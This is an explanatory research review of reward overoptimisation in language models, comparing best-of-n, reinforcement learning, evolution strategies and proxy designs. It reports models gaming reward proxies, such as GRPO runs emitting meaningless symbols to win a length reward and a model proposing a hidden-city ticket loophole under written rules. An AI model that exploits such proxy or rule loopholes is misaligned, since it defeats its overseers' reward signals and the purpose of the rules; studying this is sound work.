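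The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling doesn't include the reward, so a reward model that ranked answers in a meaningless order would produce the same KL divergence as a perfect one, without improving the quality of the answers.

Reinforcement learning accumulates KL divergence differently, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of it may not affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

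When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score. The choice of horizontal axis therefore changes which method looks better.

They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It ended the run at a smaller divergence but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues' much worse result without a penalty is consistent with this, since that run may have reached too large a divergence.

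### How far the data allow a search to go

Gao and colleagues found that more training data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

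√min(log M, K).

The reasoning resembles the earlier calculation for the best of N designs. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws is above average by at most σ√(2 log 2M), so no method can use the comparisons to gain more than this. The exact bound is very slightly larger. Separately, a policy with a KL budget of K can gain at most σ√(2K), and the smaller of the two limits applies.

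The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 nats. If 300 comparisons are relevant to a prompt, the budget is about 5.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at roughly n = 800. The theory determines these figures only up to a constant factor, so they show how the budget should grow but not what value is safe.

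Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It fitted both best-of-n and "policy tilting", which reweights answers by their predicted reward, as in the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem. Neither method involves a long training run, so part of the difference between Gao and colleagues' two curves may come from how reinforcement learning uses its KL budget.

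### When a larger n hurts

According to Aminian and colleagues, earlier theoretical work showed that best-of-n overoptimises at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed. But only some kinds of error make a larger n harmful, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out which ones in *Whether or Where?*.

They let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at quantile u of the reward model's scores. The average quality of best-of-n is then

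V(n) = ∫ Q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du.

At n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and a fall in V at large n means that Q falls near the top of the score range. If Q has a single peak, V has at most one, so a developer can stop increasing n at the first real decline in V.

A simple case shows why the type of error matters. Suppose half of the answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. The reward model scores each answer as its true quality plus an independent error. A good answer scores s if its error is s − 1, and a bad one if its error is s. The table shows the odds that an answer with a given score is good.

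| Error distribution | Odds at a score of 5 | Odds at a score of 10 | Quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 90 to 1 | 13,000 to 1 | keeps rising |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, density falling as 1/t⁴ | 2.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | falls back to that of a random answer |

When the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, best-of-n has a version of the problem that Kwa and colleagues described for the KL penalty. Error alone produces extreme scores so easily that such scores are almost no evidence of quality.

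Normally distributed errors can be even more harmful if they are larger for bad answers. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for bad answers and 1 for good ones, an answer that scores 5 is about 65 times more likely to be bad than good. Best-of-n then ends up worse than picking at random. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, best-of-n's performance still declined even though the reward model had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

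Such declines were rare in their tests on real answers. They generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, quality never declined by a statistically significant amount. When they saw only the answer, one reward model's accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. In a larger public collection with 32 answers per prompt, failures occurred only in writing code.

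Testing best-of-n with 32 or 256 answers can't rule out a decline at larger n. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, best-of-n will seldom sample one until n is in the thousands. But Yu, Wu and Block found large declines by n = 512, so the result also depends heavily on the reward model and the task.

One remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws the final answer at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the predicted reward and T is a temperature. If three answers score 1, 2 and 4, the highest-scoring answer has an 84% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and a 48% chance at a temperature of 4. Aminian and colleagues found that the added randomness helps most when the reward model is poor. With an accurate reward model, it loses some of the benefit of sampling several answers.

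### Evolution strategies and short nonsense

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that an optimiser resists reward hacking. Its method creates 30 copies of a language model, adds a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well. The paper compares this method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

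One experiment compared GRPO with evolution strategies for tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers. The reward depended on length, not on whether the answer was right. With a KL penalty weight of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced just a few meaningless symbols. Higher weights prevented this. Evolution strategies never produced such answers, even without a KL penalty.

The table gives the average reward and KL divergence, with standard deviations over the runs, for the settings that scored above 0.85.

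| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, KL weight 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 |

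The first two rows leave out the runs that produced nonsense. Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times, so each of those rows averages at most three runs, but they did not publish the number of failures. The evidence from the runs without failures is also limited. Four such runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%, and all twelve, across the three noise levels tested, with a rate of up to 22%.

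The experiment also differs greatly from one with a learned reward model, because a length rule makes no predictions that could be wrong. Short nonsense satisfies the rule because the rule doesn't require the answer to make sense. Training used only two questions, one asking for 3 + 5 and one asking whether penguins can fly, and the evaluation used eight others.

The two methods also generated their answers differently. GRPO samples words at random, so it can produce an odd symbol by chance, earn a high reward and learn to repeat it. The perturbed copies in the evolution strategy always gave their most likely answer. That difference alone could have kept the odd symbols out of the search, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the optimiser's.

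### Does averaging smooth away exploits?

Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that evolution strategies optimise the average reward of a group of perturbed models. An exploit that needs precise weights would fail in most of them, so its average reward would be low. In the beam example, averaging kept a search out of the narrow pocket for the same reason.

The argument depends on how narrow the exploit is. Suppose sensible short answers score 0.85 throughout the cloud, while an exploit scores 1 if the weights are within a certain distance of its centre along one direction, and 0 otherwise. If that distance is one standard deviation of the noise, 68% of the copies in a cloud centred on the exploit score 1. The average is then 0.68, and the search moves towards the sensible answers. At two standard deviations the average is 0.95, and the search moves towards the exploit.

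Nobody has measured how wide the nonsense exploit is, and Qiu and colleagues say their hypothesis lacks direct evidence. One test would be to add noise to the weights of both the GRPO models that produced nonsense and the models that give sensible short answers. If the hypothesis is right, reward should fall sharply for the nonsense models and change little for the others.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and with evolution strategies, on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, one after another. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far.

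Most of that movement did nothing for the task. With only 30 copies to estimate the best direction among billions, each step contains a large random part, and these parts add up like a random walk. Hoy and colleagues' theory gives the expected distance as

α√(DT/N),

where α is the step size, D the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the distance is about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28, while GRPO had moved 1.00.

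These numbers also limit how smoothing could remove an exploit. At Hoy and colleagues' noise level of 0.0015, each perturbed copy is about 95 units from the current model, but that distance is spread over four billion directions. Along any single direction, such as the one GRPO follows, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0015, which is too small to blur an exploit that extends for even a tenth of a unit in that direction. The noise could remove such an exploit only if the exploit is sensitive to billions of small, unrelated changes at once.

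Other results also fit a broad, flat solution. Accuracy rose quickly along GRPO's direction and dropped soon beyond the trained model, whereas it rose gradually along the evolution strategy's direction. Models on the straight line between the two solutions also did well, which suggests the methods had found different parts of the same good region. However, all the tasks rewarded correct answers, and Hoy and colleagues didn't look for reward hacking.

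They also found that the low KL divergence in Qiu and colleagues' experiment isn't a general advantage of evolution strategies. On the first task, evolution strategies changed the model's answers slightly less than GRPO, with a divergence of 0.21 against 0.38. But training on mathematics with evolution strategies then shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. After all four tasks, accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. Evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions. The KL results varied a lot between the three random seeds.

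### Searching for loopholes in written rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which several methods get the same number of attempts at the same imperfect rules. The researchers built 72 simulated settings where an actor earns points under a set of regulations. Of these, 32 came from real regulations with the later amendments removed, 20 were invented settings with planted loopholes, and 20 moved those same loopholes to fictional worlds.

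In each setting, a language model writes a plan, and a second model simulates the outcome and scores it. In one setting, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained language model proposed buying a ticket to a city beyond the destination, getting off at the stopover and carrying only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final stop. After a plan succeeds, the program adds a rule against it and continues the search.

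Liu and colleagues compared four methods:

- Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights after each round.
- Best-of-n uses all its attempts at once, without seeing any of the new rules.
- Repeated prompting shows the unchanged model the growing list of rules.
- Evolutionary search has a language model combine and alter the written plans.

The last method edits text rather than weights, so it is closer to a genetic algorithm than to Qiu and colleagues' method. The table shows the average percentage of known loopholes in the rules that each method found.

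| Method | Historical | Invented | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

Reinforcement learning clearly did best on the historical rules. It matched evolutionary search on the invented rules but did much worse than both evolutionary search and best-of-n on the fictional ones, although the invented and fictional rules had the same planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues suggest that real regulations contain many interacting weaknesses, which favour a method that keeps adapting, while the planted loopholes run out sooner.

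The training data mattered at least as much as the method. A model trained on the historical rules found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in the other two sets than models trained directly on those sets. The score relies on a language model to classify whether a plan matches a known loophole. Its classifications agreed with human judgement on 93 of 100 historical examples, so small differences in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

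They also multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed the share of loopholes that reinforcement learning eventually found. This is probably because a loophole complies with the written rules, so many plans that use one incur no penalty to multiply. Similarly, a design that a surrogate wrongly predicts to be feasible incurs no penalty. A KL penalty also made little difference in three settings. Making the model's sampling less random reduced the average share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%, but it did so by limiting exploration in general.

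### The location of the error

A numerical example by Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows how the order of the methods can change with nothing altered except the proxy. A language model has five possible outputs, with these original probabilities, true rewards and scores under two proxies:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
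| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The original model's average true reward is 0.31.

Wahi compares three ways of optimising each proxy. The flexible method represents tuning the weights and can change the five probabilities freely, subject to a KL penalty that gradually weakens. The second method is best-of-n, with n up to 4,096. The restricted method represents changing the prompt and can only shift probability towards one end of the list or the other, up to a fixed limit. It is a mathematical stand-in and doesn't describe how real prompts behave.

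The table gives the average true reward. The final values for the flexible method and best-of-n under proxy B, and the peak for the restricted method, follow from Wahi's formulas.

| Method | Proxy A, highest | Proxy A, final | Proxy B, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Restricted | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, the restricted method does best because its limit stops it from putting all the probability on output e. With proxy B, the restriction gives no protection because the overrated output is already common, and the flexible method does better.

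The stopping point matters just as much. With proxy A, best-of-n has the highest peak of the three methods, at n = 8, but the lowest final value. With proxy B, it lowers the average true reward from the start, from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2. The final settings are arbitrary, so the last two columns don't compare the methods at equal amounts of optimisation.

Distance from the original model doesn't determine which policy exploits the proxy more, either. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely under the original model and equally worthless, but the proxy overrates one of them. One policy has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the original and reduces the overrated output's probability to 15%. Another has a divergence of only 0.013 but raises that probability to 40%, so it exploits the error more despite staying closer to the original.

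If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width W, limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy to K means the average overestimate can increase by at most W√(K/2). For W = 1, this bound is 0.1 at a divergence of 0.02. At a divergence of 2 it is 1, which is uninformative because the increase can never exceed W. The bound is the same for every optimisation method, so it can't be used to predict which method will come closest to it.

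These examples show that no single ranking of optimisers, as people actually run them, holds for every proxy. Wahi proves a weaker result, that if one method can produce every policy that another can, the first method's worst possible overestimate is at least as large as the second's. But a method's search may never find its worst policy. The flexible method can represent every distribution that best-of-n produces, yet best-of-n had the lower final reward with both proxies.
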